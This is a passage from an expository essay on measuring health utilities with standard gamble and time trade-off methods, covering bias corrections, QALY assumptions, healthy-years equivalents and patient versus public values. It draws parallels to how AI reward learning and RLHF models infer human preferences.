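The two methods' agreement after correction is almost no evidence for correcting for loss aversion, even though that correction lowers the trade-off values the most. If every year counts the same, correcting a time trade-off for loss aversion uses the same formula as correcting a gamble, with the fraction of years the patient keeps in place of p. With a loss aversion of 2, the pain-first patient's answers of 0.70 and 0.65 become 0.54 and 0.48, which are slightly further apart than before. Similarly, correcting the students' answers for loss aversion alone left gaps of 0.09 to 0.11 between the methods, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 in the raw data.

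Correcting for probability weighting did more to bring the methods together. With that correction alone, the gamble gave 0.643 and 0.597 for the two milder states, close to the raw trade-off values of 0.665 and 0.605. The methods roughly agree at about 0.65 for the mildest state if we don't correct for loss aversion, and at about 0.50 if we do. The worst state gives some support to the full correction, since correcting for weighting alone left a gap of 0.07.

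van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, ran into the same difficulty with 43 healthy people who valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis. The right correction depends on the reference point, which nobody observes. A respondent who takes the health state as her reference point sees a possible gain and a possible loss. If her reference point is death, she sees only gains, and if it is full health, only losses. With the standard estimates, an answer of 0.85 becomes 0.57, 0.65 or 0.78 respectively. An operation with a 70% chance of cure would be right for her under two of these assumptions and wrong under the other.

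The gains-only correction agreed best with the time trade-off, but van Osch and colleagues thought it was probably wrong, because the interview asks people to imagine being in the health state now and hardly anyone uses immediate death as their reference point. They preferred the mixed correction, which gave lower values, and concluded that time trade-off values are also too high.

Doctor and colleagues used rating scales to reach the opposite conclusion about the time trade-off. The influence of the other health states on a rating differs from study to study, so it should shrink in an average over many studies. Across 19 studies, ratings and time trade-off values were about the same. Across 16 studies, gamble values were higher than ratings, and the full correction removed the difference. This suggests that the time trade-off needs no correction, whereas correction lowered the Rotterdam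 students' trade-off values by more than a quarter. The argument also assumes that rating scales have no consistent bias of their own, and Doctor and colleagues acknowledge that there could be one nobody has found.

### Asking people which number is right

Researchers can also test a correction by showing people their own values. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2020), in *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?*, did this with 119 students, who saw their values from both methods. The students tended to say that the time trade-off represented their view better, especially for severe states, and on average they lowered their values when given the chance.

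Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023), in *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, asked 66 German students whether they preferred their corrected or uncorrected values. Most preferred the uncorrected values, though the majority was statistically significant only for the mildest health state. The students then set a value for each state directly on a slider. The slider means were closer to the uncorrected values for all three states. For the middle state, the mean was 0.733 before correction, 0.481 after it and 0.631 on the slider.

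Members of the Dutch public reacted in much the same way. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) reports interviews with 150 of them, who could revise their values for six health states. Depending on the state, between 38% and 69% kept their value, and those who changed it lowered it more often than they raised it. For one moderate state, the mean fell from 0.80 to 0.76, while the correction would have taken it to 0.70 or below. For the worst state that the EQ-5D can describe, the mean fell from −0.68 to −0.72, while the correction gave −0.94 with one assumed reference point and −3.41 with another.

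These results suggest that raw time trade-off values are somewhat too high and that the correction lowers them too much, but the evidence is weak. People who have just seen a number tend to stay near it, and they give up nothing by moving a slider, so they may be answering a different question. The slider in the Dutch study also stopped at −1. Lipman and colleagues doubt that a "true" utility exists for any of the numbers to match.

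*A comparison of individual and collective decision making for standard gamble* found that neither practice nor discussion removed the gap between the methods. Either might have done so if the gap came from carelessness or inexperience. The gap was small to begin with, at 0.03 on average, but it was larger for severe states.

### Recovering a preference or overriding it

One argument for correcting answers is that the uncorrected formula also makes assumptions. It sets loss aversion to 1 and assumes that people take every probability at face value, which is wrong for most people. Bleichrodt argues that expected utility is still the best standard for making decisions, so decisions should not reflect distortions in the answers. This is most convincing for probability weighting. A patient who treats a 70% chance as 55% has misjudged the probability, and it doesn't help her if her doctor copies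 the mistake. It is also hard to see why a health state should be worth less to her because the interviewer fixed the healthy years instead of the sick ones.

Loss aversion is more difficult. The patient who was indifferent at 85% has told the interviewer that she would refuse an operation with an 80% chance of cure and a 20% chance of death. The surgeon is now offering her that operation, and under the correction he should still recommend it. She may be overreacting to the word "death", or she may think that dying next week from an operation she chose is worse than the formula allows, perhaps because her children would have to live with it. Expected utility can accommodate this if we describe the outcome as "death from an operation she chose" and give it a lower utility than other deaths. The number she gave would then need no correction for this decision.

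Correcting a patient's answers is easier to defend when the utility will be used for something other than her own treatment. A health service deciding whether to fund a painkiller has no reason to include patients' dread of dying in surgery. When the decision is about the patient's own operation, it is more sensible to show her that her answers conflict and ask again. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose corrected utilities only for cases where an interactive session to sort out the biases is not possible.

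Correcting one patient's answer also requires knowing her loss aversion, which is hard to measure. In the Dutch interviews, the researchers measured it twice, once with ten more years of life as the reference point and once with twenty. Each time they classified people as loss averse, neutral or gain seeking. The two classifications matched for 75% of people, compared with the 60% expected by chance. The surgeon's advice depends on whether the patient's loss aversion is above 1.4, and measurements this unstable could easily put her on the wrong side of that threshold.

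### The same problem in reward learning

If we know nothing about the patient's loss aversion, her answer of 0.85 is compatible with any utility between 0 and 1. It would imply a utility of 0.85 if her loss aversion were 1, 0.74 if it were 2, and 0.50 if it were 5.7. A system that learns rewards from people also has to assume, in its response model, how their answers relate to what they value.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into actions. The planner is a response model that covers all behaviour. Even if we knew what a person would do in every situation, many combinations of reward and planner would fit. She might be perfectly rational, with a reward for doing exactly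 what she does. She might be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action, with that reward reversed. Or she might want nothing and act from fixed habits.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd pairs above. Any explanation has to encode the person's behaviour, and a program that does so needs only a few more lines to become one of these pairs. Each pair is therefore almost as simple as any explanation could be. A realistic account, which describes human desires and human biases separately, is probably more complicated. To prefer it, we need assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and we cannot get those from the behaviour itself.

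A few modest assumptions exclude the absurd pairs, such as one in which patients want the opposite of everything they choose, but these assumptions don't settle the dispute about the operation. "She wants to avoid dying from her own choice" and "she overweights losses" are both reasonable explanations, and they can predict the same answers. The extra questions in Rotterdam measured how large loss aversion was, but could not show whether the answers should be corrected for it.

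Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked how wrong a response model can be before it leads to the wrong reward, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Some errors are harmless. A common model assumes that people choose better actions more often, with random mistakes. If real people make mistakes at a different rate, the model can still find the right behaviour, as long as the action they choose most often is the best one. But the standard models are not robust to a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future, which is also the problem with the time trade-off. Loss aversion causes trouble too, because it breaks the condition that the most frequent choice is the best one. If the corrected utility is the true one, the patient's most frequent answer to the surgeon's offer is wrong, and asking her repeatedly would only make the system more confident in it.

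Developers who correct for bias have also tested their corrections by checking agreement with another measure. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model judges pairs of chatbot answers, and it favoured long ones. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Yann Dubois and colleagues estimated the effect of length and calculated what the judgements would have been for answers of equal length. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Later that year, the site's operators found that length and formatting influenced the voters too, and introduced their own correction. The first correction had therefore brought AlpacaEval closer to a standard that was itself biased towards long answers.

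The alternative is to change how people answer, so that the response model fits them better. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They showed people the quantities that the model assumes they compare, trained them to follow the model, or reworded the question. All three approaches made people's choices fit the model better. This resembles the interactive session that Bleichrodt and colleagues would prefer to a formula, and it carries a similar risk. These approaches aim to change people's answers without changing what they want, so a patient who has learned to answer like an expected-utility maximizer may still dread the operation, and their answers may no longer show it.

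## Valuing a whole course of treatment

The standard gamble and the time trade-off usually value a single health state that lasts until death. But a patient in adaptive treatment rarely stays in one state. She may spend months without improving, change treatment, have some good years and then relapse. Health economists value such a course by multiplying each period's utility by its length and adding the results. If the pain-first patient spends two years unimproved, three in the active state and five in the comfortable one, her course is worth 2 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.80 = 7.1 QALYs.

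The sum is convenient because it needs only three utilities to value every course through those three states. Whether it matches her preferences depends on how she thinks about time.

### What the sum assumes

Joseph Pliskin, Donald Shepard and Milton Weinstein worked out conditions for multiplying utility by years in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* (1980). They were thinking of heart and kidney disease, where the best treatment can depend on how a patient trades length of life against health. Suppose a patient satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and her health stays constant until death. Three conditions then guarantee that the product is right:

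- Mutual utility independence: her choices between gambles on health do not depend on how long she will live, and her choices between gambles on length of life do not depend on her health. She breaks this if she would risk surgery for her back with thirty years ahead of her, but not with two.
- Constant proportional trade-off: as the time trade-off also assumes, the share of her life she would give up does not depend on its length. A father whose son graduates in three years breaks this if he would give up five years out of twenty, but no part of three.
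- Risk neutrality over life years: in any given state, she cares only about the average length of life. A mother who needs ten years to raise her children breaks this if she prefers ten years for certain to a coin toss between two years and twenty.

Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, showed that the last condition, risk neutrality, is nearly enough on its own to give the QALY model. If a patient is risk-neutral about years in a health state, the graph of her utility against years in that state is a straight line. Zero years in any state means immediate death, so the lines for all states start from the same point, which we can set to 0. Her utility for T years is then the slope of the line times T, and the QALY model calls this slope the utility of the state. The other two conditions follow, so evidence against either is also evidence against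 risk neutrality. Bleichrodt and colleagues thought that people are generally not risk-neutral about life years and that QALYs are at best an approximation. Counting discounted years instead of calendar years improves the approximation.

Valuing health that changes over time requires a further condition, additive separability, which means that the value of a period must not depend on what comes before or after it. The condition fails if a patient finds a year of drowsy comfort a relief after severe pain but a disappointment after good health.

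*The QALY model and individual preferences for health states and health profiles* (Tsuchiya and Dolan, 2005) reviewed 20 studies that tested these assumptions. In one, 37 executives and firefighters accepted an average 14% risk of death to avoid losing their speech, but none accepted any risk if they had less than five years to live. In another, 114 elderly people answered standard gambles over one year and over twenty years, and only about a quarter satisfied utility independence. Pliskin and colleagues' own test had ten respondents, all physicians, economists or statisticians. Most violated constant proportional trade-off, yet the group's average answers for five years and fifteen years were close.

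Tsuchiya and Dolan found the same pattern elsewhere. People break the conditions in different directions, and much of this cancels out in averages. That is reassuring for a health service that uses average utilities, but it doesn't help a doctor planning treatment for one patient.

### When more time is worse

Multiplying utility by years also implies that if a short time in some state is better than death, a longer time is better still. Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982), in *Attitudes Toward Quality of Survival*, found otherwise. They asked 20 health professionals about seven health states lasting three months, eight years or the rest of the person's expected life, always followed by death. The longer the time and the worse the state, the more of them preferred to die immediately. Sutherland and colleagues called the time beyond which a person prefers immediate death the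 maximal endurable time. Up to 75% of respondents had one, depending on the state.

Forty years in a health state with a utility of 0.20 add up to 8 QALYs, so maximizing QALYs would mean recommending them over seven years in full health. A patient who could bear that state for only five years would be horrified by the recommendation.

*Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with 90 economics students in Murcia. The students compared 0, 13, 24, 38 and 57 years in each of seven health states, ranking all five durations in one session and choosing between pairs in two others. In the choices, 43 students wanted more time up to some point and less after it for at least one state, and in the rankings 64 did. This pattern was most common for states of middling severity, since people tend to find mild states worth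 living in for any length of time and the worst states unbearable from the start.

Some of these preferences may be unreliable. Twenty students made circular choices, and for some states up to a third of the students reversed a preference between the two tasks. The students were about twenty years old and were imagining decades of illness. Even so, only six students in the choice task and one in the ranking task always wanted more time in every state.

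Time trade-off interviews can hide the problem. In a Dutch study that Tsuchiya and Dolan describe, 58% of 86 female students preferred living 25 years with metastasised breast cancer to living 50. But 74% of that 58% gave time trade-off answers that implied the 50 years were better. A likely reason is that respondents use a rule of thumb and double the healthy years they ask for when the interviewer doubles the years in poor health. People who follow this rule will appear to satisfy constant proportional trade-off whatever they want, so the studies that found it to hold on average are weaker evidence than they seem.

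### The order of good and bad years

Suppose the pain-first patient has ten years to live. One course of treatment gives her five comfortable years, then five unimproved ones because her drug stops working. The other gives her five unimproved years, then a new treatment that makes her comfortable for the last five. Both are worth 5 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.50 = 6.5 QALYs, but she prefers the second because she would spend the good years of the first dreading the relapse. Discounting at 5% a year makes the mismatch worse, since it values the first course at 5.4 QALYs and the second at 5.1.

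In another study from Tsuchiya and Dolan's review, 104 respondents, mostly medical students, valued ten years split between the best and worst health they could imagine, in both orders. With a 5% discount rate, about two-thirds gave answers consistent with adding up the value of each year. Most of the others wanted the best years last, and a few wanted them first.

Richardson, Hall and Salkeld (1996), in *The Measurement of Utility in Multiphase Health States*, tested the sum on breast cancer by interviewing 63 women who did not have the disease. The women valued three health states separately, and then a single course that went through all three, getting worse each time and ending in death. Adding up the separate values gave 30–50% more QALYs than valuing the course directly. The researchers explained the gap by saying that knowing about the coming death makes the years before it worse.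 An interviewer could allow for this by describing the first state as "fairly well, but expecting to get worse" and asking for its utility again, but would then need a separate description for every future the patient might expect.

In *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997) interviewed 121 pregnant women who were choosing between two prenatal tests, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis. Each woman valued eight paths, which combined a test, its result and what followed, including a possible miscarriage and its effect on her fertility. She also valued the separate states that made up the paths. Values calculated from the states tended to be higher than the values women gave the paths directly, even for a path that did not deteriorate, and a woman's scores for the states poorly predicted her scores for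 the paths.

The group's average path scores were much easier to predict. Regressions on the state scores explained 85% or 82% of the variation, depending on how the researchers anchored the scale. But those regressions used whatever weights fitted best, and weighting each state by its duration, as a QALY does, did not work. Kuppermann and colleagues therefore advised asking about whole paths for decisions about one patient. For population averages, they suggested asking a smaller group about paths and using the resulting weights for everyone else.

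*Holistic versus Composite Preferences for Lifetime Treatment Sequences for Type 2 Diabetes* (Mackeigan, O'Brien and Oh, 1999) is the main evidence on the other side. The researchers asked 101 patients about treatments lasting 30 years and found no significant difference between the direct and the calculated scores. However, the health differences between the treatments were minor, so the order could have little effect. More worryingly, neither set of scores agreed well with the patients' own rankings of the treatments, which suggests that asking about a whole path removes the need to add up its parts but doesn't guarantee a good answer.

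A coin toss gives a cleaner test, because discounting cannot affect the result. The first gamble offers an equal chance of good health throughout or bad health throughout. The second offers an equal chance of good health followed by bad, or bad followed by good. In both gambles, the person has a 50% chance of good health in each half of the period, so anyone who simply adds up the value of the two halves should be indifferent. When a researcher offered this choice to 29 members of the British public, 13 took the first gamble, 15 took the second and one was indifferent. People might take the first because they hate decline, or the second because they want to be sure of at least a few good years. Tsuchiya and Dolan caution that, with so few people and such an even split, the answers could also be noise.

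### Healthy-years equivalents

One could avoid adding up states by valuing the whole course directly. Mehrez and Gafni (1989), in *Quality-adjusted Life Years, Utility Theory, and Healthy-years Equivalents*, proposed doing this in two steps. First, the interviewer uses a standard gamble to find the odds of ten years in full health versus immediate death at which the patient is indifferent between the gamble and the full course. The interviewer then keeps the gamble at those odds and asks how many healthy years for certain would be just as good. Her answer is the course's healthy-years equivalent.

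For the course that ends in relapse, the pain-first patient is indifferent at a 55% chance of full health. She then says that this gamble is as good as five healthy years for certain. Her answers for all four ways of combining the two states might look like this:

| Ten-year course | QALYs | Chance of full health at indifference | Healthy-years equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable throughout | 8.0 | 0.80 | 7.5 |
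| Unimproved, then comfortable | 6.5 | 0.65 | 6.0 |
| Comfortable, then unimproved | 6.5 | 0.55 | 5.0 |
| Unimproved throughout | 5.0 | 0.50 | 4.5 |

The healthy-years equivalents reflect her dislike of relapse, which the QALYs miss. Critics replied that the second gamble is pointless. If the course is as good as the gamble, and the gamble is as good as five healthy years, then by transitivity the course is as good as five healthy years. The interviewer could have learned this by asking a single time trade-off question about the whole course. *Healthy Years Equivalents Versus Time Trade-off* (1997) presents the criticism that the procedure adds uncertainty in the first stage and removes it in the second, which makes it at best a cumbersome time trade-off.

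Mehrez and Gafni rejected this in *Healthy-years Equivalents versus Quality-adjusted Life Years*, arguing that it ignores the difference between choices under certainty and under uncertainty. People do answer the two kinds of question differently. But the full procedure removes the uncertainty, and so loses the information about risk that a treatment decision needs. The pain-first patient gives five healthy years a utility of 0.55, so she prefers them to a coin toss between ten healthy years and death, which has an expected utility of 0.50. Yet the average healthy-years equivalent is 5 in both cases. To choose between risky treatments, a doctor should use the answers from the first gamble and skip the second.

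Wakker (1996), in *A Criticism of Healthy-years Equivalents*, also concluded that the measure is unsound. In a further exchange, Wakker argued that its generality is a drawback. Because the measure allows any transitive preferences, a patient's answers about some courses predict nothing about the others beyond what transitivity implies. The interviewer therefore has to ask about every course, and there are 59,049 of them if the patient can be in any of three health states in each of ten years.

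This objection is much weaker for a short treatment plan. In the back-pain example from the start, patients are comfortable, active or unimproved after the first treatment, and only those who are unimproved try a second. There are five possible sequences of health states, and an interviewer could ask about all of them. For longer illnesses, Janssen, Birnie and Bonsel, in *A Head-to-Head Comparison of the Standard Quality-Adjusted Life Year Model*, studied a compromise in which respondents give one value to a whole year, including its flare-ups and recoveries. This can capture the pattern within a year, but adding up the yearly values would still ignore the order of the years.

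### Rewards that add up

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of sum. The system receives a reward at each step and is trained to find a policy that maximizes the expected total, often with later rewards discounted. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose can be expressed as maximizing an expected total of rewards.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences have to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, which the researchers call temporal γ-indifference. If t is one step and A and B are two futures that could follow it, the fifth axiom requires that

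u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference in value between them, but it cannot enlarge or reverse it. If γ(t) is 1, meaning there is no discounting, the difference must stay the same. Suppose a coin toss will give a patient either ten good years or ten bad ones, and she has to go through twelve weeks of hard treatment before one of these outcomes. Without discounting, she must be indifferent to whether the treatment comes before the good years or the bad ones.

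The five axioms hold if and only if there is a reward r(t) that depends only on the latest step, known as a Markov reward, such that

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The pain-first patient's preferences do not fit this formula with a fixed discount rate. A comfortable second half is worth 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 more to her than an unimproved one if the first half was comfortable, but only 0.15 more if the first half was unimproved. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step, which can account for some differences like this, but no discount can make a preference between two outcomes reverse depending on what came before. A patient who wants five active years and five restful ones, in either order, would choose rest after activity and activity after rest, so no Markov reward on her current health can represent her preferences.

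*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) includes a proof that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, along with efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task has one. The algorithms need a precise description of the task, which a system doesn't have when it must learn its goal from people.

Developers can instead ask people to judge whole trajectories, meaning complete records of what the system did. A judge who sees the entire record can take the order of events into account. But the system will also produce trajectories that nobody has judged, so it needs a way to generalize. Developers often assume that a trajectory's value is the sum of its steps' rewards, then find the rewards that best explain people's comparisons. This reintroduces the additive assumption, even though nobody asked the judges to value single steps. In the prenatal study, regressions predicted the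 average woman's path scores well, but individual women's scores remained hard to predict. A developer who checks a reward model only against average ratings could miss the same problem.

### Adding history to the state

The usual fix is to let the reward depend on the past. For the pain-first patient, a system could add 0.40 for each comfortable half and 0.25 for each unimproved one, and subtract 0.10 when an unimproved half follows a comfortable one. This gives 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50 for the four courses, matching her answers. To do this, the system only has to include her previous health in its description of her current state.

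In principle, this works for any order effect. Bowling and colleagues point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are enough if the reward for a step may depend on everything before it. The reward is then the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. But the system has to remember the whole history, and someone has to find out what each history is worth.

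Making the reward depend on a patient's history complicates both the interviews and the statistics. With three health states, recording the current period and the two before it gives 27 possible histories. The OPTIMIZE trial in back pain randomized 423 patients at its second stage. Splitting them evenly across 27 histories would leave about 16 in each, to be divided between two treatments. A shorter record is easier to work with, but someone has to decide what goes in it. If the state records only whether a patient has just got worse, but she is more bothered by the total number of years in pain, the reward will still be wrong.

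Wakker's objection to healthy-years equivalents also applies to a reward that may depend on the whole history. Such a reward can fit any scores for the trajectories people have judged, but without further assumptions it doesn't predict scores for any others. Although the additive model is often wrong, it does predict scores for new trajectories, so people can test it and find where it fails.

Some goals can't be expressed as rewards, however much history the state includes. Suppose a clinic wants as much pain relief as possible while keeping the average risk of addiction at or below 4%. A strong opioid gives 8 points of relief with a 6% risk, and a weaker drug gives 5 points with a 2% risk, so the clinic has to choose the weaker drug. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the insurer will refuse to pay, in which case the patient gets no drug. The strong opioid's average risk falls to 3%,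 so the clinic would now choose it, for 4 points of expected relief against 2.5. This violates the independence axiom, which says that adding the same chance of no treatment to both options shouldn't change which one is preferred. If the insurer then agrees to pay, the clinic has to switch back to the weaker drug. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can conflict with the axioms. The clinic could avoid the switch by limiting each patient's own risk after the insurer has decided.

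Completeness can fail as well. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a reward function can only encode goals under which any two outcomes can be compared. The standard gamble relies on the same assumption. When the pain-first patient could not choose at a 70% chance of full health, the interviewer recorded that she was indifferent. If she was, a 71% chance should have been enough for her to accept. But if she could not weigh a risk of death against years of pain, she might also have been unable to choose at 75%, and her utility of 0.70 would imply a precise preference that she did not have.

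## Whose preferences count, and at what time

The answer to a utility question depends on who answers it and when. A patient who has lived with back pain for years tends to give it a higher utility than a healthy person imagining it, and her answer may change once treatment begins. Some patients cannot answer, so the answer has to come from a relative or a statistical model.

### Patients and the public

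Studies that compare patients with the public often change both whose values researchers collect and what those people are valuing. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* separates these two questions. Patients usually value their own current health, while members of the public usually value a written description of a health state.

Whether patients value their own health or a description seems to matter more than whether the people asked are patients. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) pooled 30 studies of patients and people without the illness. Patients gave values 0.05 higher in the time trade-off and 0.04 higher on rating scales, with no clear difference in the standard gamble. In the 22 time trade-off comparisons where both groups valued a description, the gap was only 0.02. In the three where patients valued their own health, it was 0.24, though that is few comparisons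 and loss aversion may explain part of the gap.

Patients with chronic low back pain value their own health moderately higher than the public does. In *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, van Dongen, van Hooff and colleagues (2019) studied 5,037 patients at a Dutch hospital. The patients rated their own health on a line, and the researchers converted the ratings to utilities, which averaged 0.515. The public's values for the health states these patients reported on the EQ-5D questionnaire averaged 0.445. The gap was larger for patients who had support from family and friends, and smaller by 0.037, or about half, for those with another illness. The severity of their back pain made no clear difference. One possible reason for the gap is that patients were rating parts of their lives that the EQ-5D's five questions don't cover.

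Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that most gaps between patients' and the public's valuations come from the way researchers measure health. Samples of the public can differ from each other by more than patients differ from the public. In *Public perception of atrial fibrillation and treatment-related adverse events in the UK* (2011), 127 people gave the milder forms of atrial fibrillation a mean value of 0.93 in the time trade-off. The same health state has a value of 0.78 in the official British set, which also came from time trade-off interviews with the public. The 127 people had also valued descriptions with added side effects, which may have made the condition alone look mild. A gap of 0.07 between patients and the public is therefore weak evidence that they disagree about back pain.

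### Adaptation, changed standards and poor forecasts

There is better evidence that healthy people misjudge what illness is like. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) studied people with kidney failure who spend about three hours three times a week connected to a machine that filters their blood. For a week, 49 patients and 49 similar healthy people carried handheld computers that beeped at random times. At each beep they recorded their mood on a scale from −2 to 2, so the results did not depend on memory.

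The patients' moods averaged 0.70 and the healthy people's 0.83, a difference that could easily be chance. But the healthy people's estimates of what their mood would be on dialysis averaged −0.38. The patients made a similar mistake in the other direction, estimating that their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the healthy group's actual average.

Another explanation is that illness changes people's standards, a change researchers call response shift. A patient may describe as "very pleasant" a mood that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues could not rule this out but doubted it, because other studies had found that the gap persists on scales with clearly defined points.

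A dialysis patient may be as cheerful as her neighbours and still be willing to give up years of life to be free of the machine, because people also care about achievement, independence and what they can do for others. The mood data show that healthy people's forecasts were wrong, but they don't measure how many years she would give up. We therefore can't conclude from them that dialysis has a utility near 1.

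How a patient has adapted also matters. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the arguments in 82 articles, including Paul Menzel's list of the forms adaptation can take. A paralysed cyclist might take up wheelchair sports, or become skilled at things that were difficult at first. Healthy people tend to overlook these real improvements in the cyclist's life. But patients can also adapt by expecting less, denying how ill they are or forgetting what full health was like. An interviewer who records a utility of 0.80 cannot tell from that number how the patient adapted.

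Adaptation may even depend on what treatment the patient expects next. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, followed 71 people after surgery that left them with an opening in the abdomen for waste. Surgeons might later be able to reverse the procedure for 41 of them. Over six months, life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale among those with permanent openings, but fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among those whose openings might be reversed. Smith and colleagues think that the hope of a reversal stopped people from adjusting. However, patients left the comparison once they had their reversal, so those still in it at six months may have been unhappy because they were still waiting. If hope does slow adjustment, adaptive treatment has a hidden drawback, because patients keep being offered something else to try. The drawback is probably worth accepting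 in most cases, and Smith and colleagues do not suggest giving people permanent openings when reversible ones are possible.

### Public budgets and individual patients

Governments disagree about whose values to use. NICE in England uses the public's, while the Swedish agency that decides which drugs to subsidize prefers those of people in the health state being valued. The usual argument for public values is that taxpayers fund the service and should decide what it buys. A related argument, based on the "veil of ignorance", is that people should choose priorities without knowing which illnesses they will get, and that healthy members of the public are closer to that position than patients are.

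Helgesson and colleagues reply that many of these arguments concern who should make decisions rather than how good or bad a health state is. For judging health states, they favour patients, who are usually better informed, though they accept that patients can also misjudge their situation. They are not convinced that patients will exaggerate to attract funding, because that would require patients to give their health low values, and they usually give higher values than the public does.

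The choice affects which treatments look worthwhile. With the Dutch patients' mean of 0.515, curing back pain for ten years is worth 4.85 QALYs, and ten extra years of life with back pain are worth 5.15. With the public's mean of 0.445, the cure is worth 5.55 and the extra years 4.45. Using patient values therefore favours life-extending treatments over cures, and using public values does the opposite. Some writers add that it would be unfair if patients who had worked hard to adapt lost funding because their illness no longer seemed so bad.

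Taxpayers can set priorities without guessing what dialysis is like. For example, they could decide how much extra weight to give the worst-off patients and let patients say how badly off they are. Versteegh and Brouwer (2016), in *Patient and general public preferences for health states*, propose a simpler approach, in which analysts report results using both patients' and the public's values. If a treatment is good value for money under only one set of values, the officials who fund it then have to explain their choice.

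The arguments about taxpayers don't apply when a patient is choosing between two treatments that the health service would fund equally. She has to live with the result, and her values may be very different from the public's average. She may still be wrong about how she will feel afterward. If she refuses a colostomy because she expects to be miserable, her doctor should tell her how people who have one describe their lives, and then let her decide. This corrects her prediction without replacing her values with someone else's.

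### Preferences before, during and after treatment

A patient's values can also change during treatment, although an apparent change may have another cause. In *Unstable Preferences*, Jansen, Stiggelbout and colleagues (2000) interviewed 55 women with breast cancer before, during and after radiotherapy. Each time, the women valued their own current health, a description of radiotherapy and a description of chemotherapy, which they were not receiving. In the time trade-off, they gave the description of radiotherapy a mean value of 0.89 before treatment and their own health a mean value of 0.92 during treatment.

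Jansen and colleagues concluded that the women's preferences had stayed the same, but that the interviewers had described a health state that did not match what the women went through. If radiotherapy had turned out better than the women feared, as it seemed to, they should also have raised their value for the description, and they did not. Their value for chemotherapy was stable too, so there was no general drift in their answers.

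Other preferences are less stable. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six aims of care three times over 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable ratings for each of five aims, including comfort and independence, but only 61% did for extending life, a preference on which decisions about life support depend heavily.

Childbirth is a harder case. Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked 18 women about anaesthesia before, during and after labour, in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (1984). A month before the birth and in early labour, they generally preferred to avoid it. They wanted pain relief in active labour, but a month after the birth they again preferred to avoid anaesthesia.

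Christensen-Szalanski explained the reversal by the way people discount the future. Suppose pain relief is worth 6 to a woman when she gets it, and having given birth without it is worth 10 a day later. If she divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t, then thirty days before labour, relief is worth 6/31 = 0.19 and going without is worth 10/32 = 0.31. During labour, relief is worth 6 and going without is worth 10/2 = 5, so she changes her mind. Discounting at a constant rate could not produce this reversal, because both values would grow by the same proportion as the birth approached.

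In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein doubted that discounting explained why the women changed their minds. Discounting should have made them do so shortly before the pain began, but they did so only once they were in pain. Women who had given birth before changed their minds too. Loewenstein thought that people who are not in pain cannot fully imagine how strongly they will want it to stop, even if they have felt it before.

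The doctor has to decide which of the woman's preferences to follow. During labour she knows best how bad the pain is, but she may be unable to think about anything else. Before and after, she can consider the birth as a whole, but she has only a faint idea of the pain. Three of her four answers favour avoiding anaesthesia, but the doctor should not decide by counting them, because an interviewer could get a different majority by asking more often during labour.

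In practice, a doctor would give her the anaesthetic. She is competent, she is the one in pain, and refusing would make her suffer for a plan she has abandoned. But few doctors would sterilize a woman who first asked for it in active labour. A current request has less authority when the person is in a temporary state and the decision is permanent. The doctor can also ask her beforehand what to do if she changes her mind during labour, and her answer would be a preference about which of her preferences to follow.

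The same problem arises when planning a sequence of treatments. Suppose the function-first patient from the back-pain example will share the pain-first patient's values by week twelve. If exercise has failed by then, she will choose duloxetine, which is worth 0.590 by her present values, instead of adding a talking therapy, which is worth 0.640. By those same present values, this lowers the worth of starting with exercise from 0.745 to 0.720. Exercise is still her best first treatment, but she can get the full 0.745 only if her doctor holds her to the original plan and gives her a treatment she no longer wants. Statistical models can allow for preferences that differ between stages, but someone still has to decide whether a change in preferences is a reason to alter the plan.

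### When treatment shapes the preference

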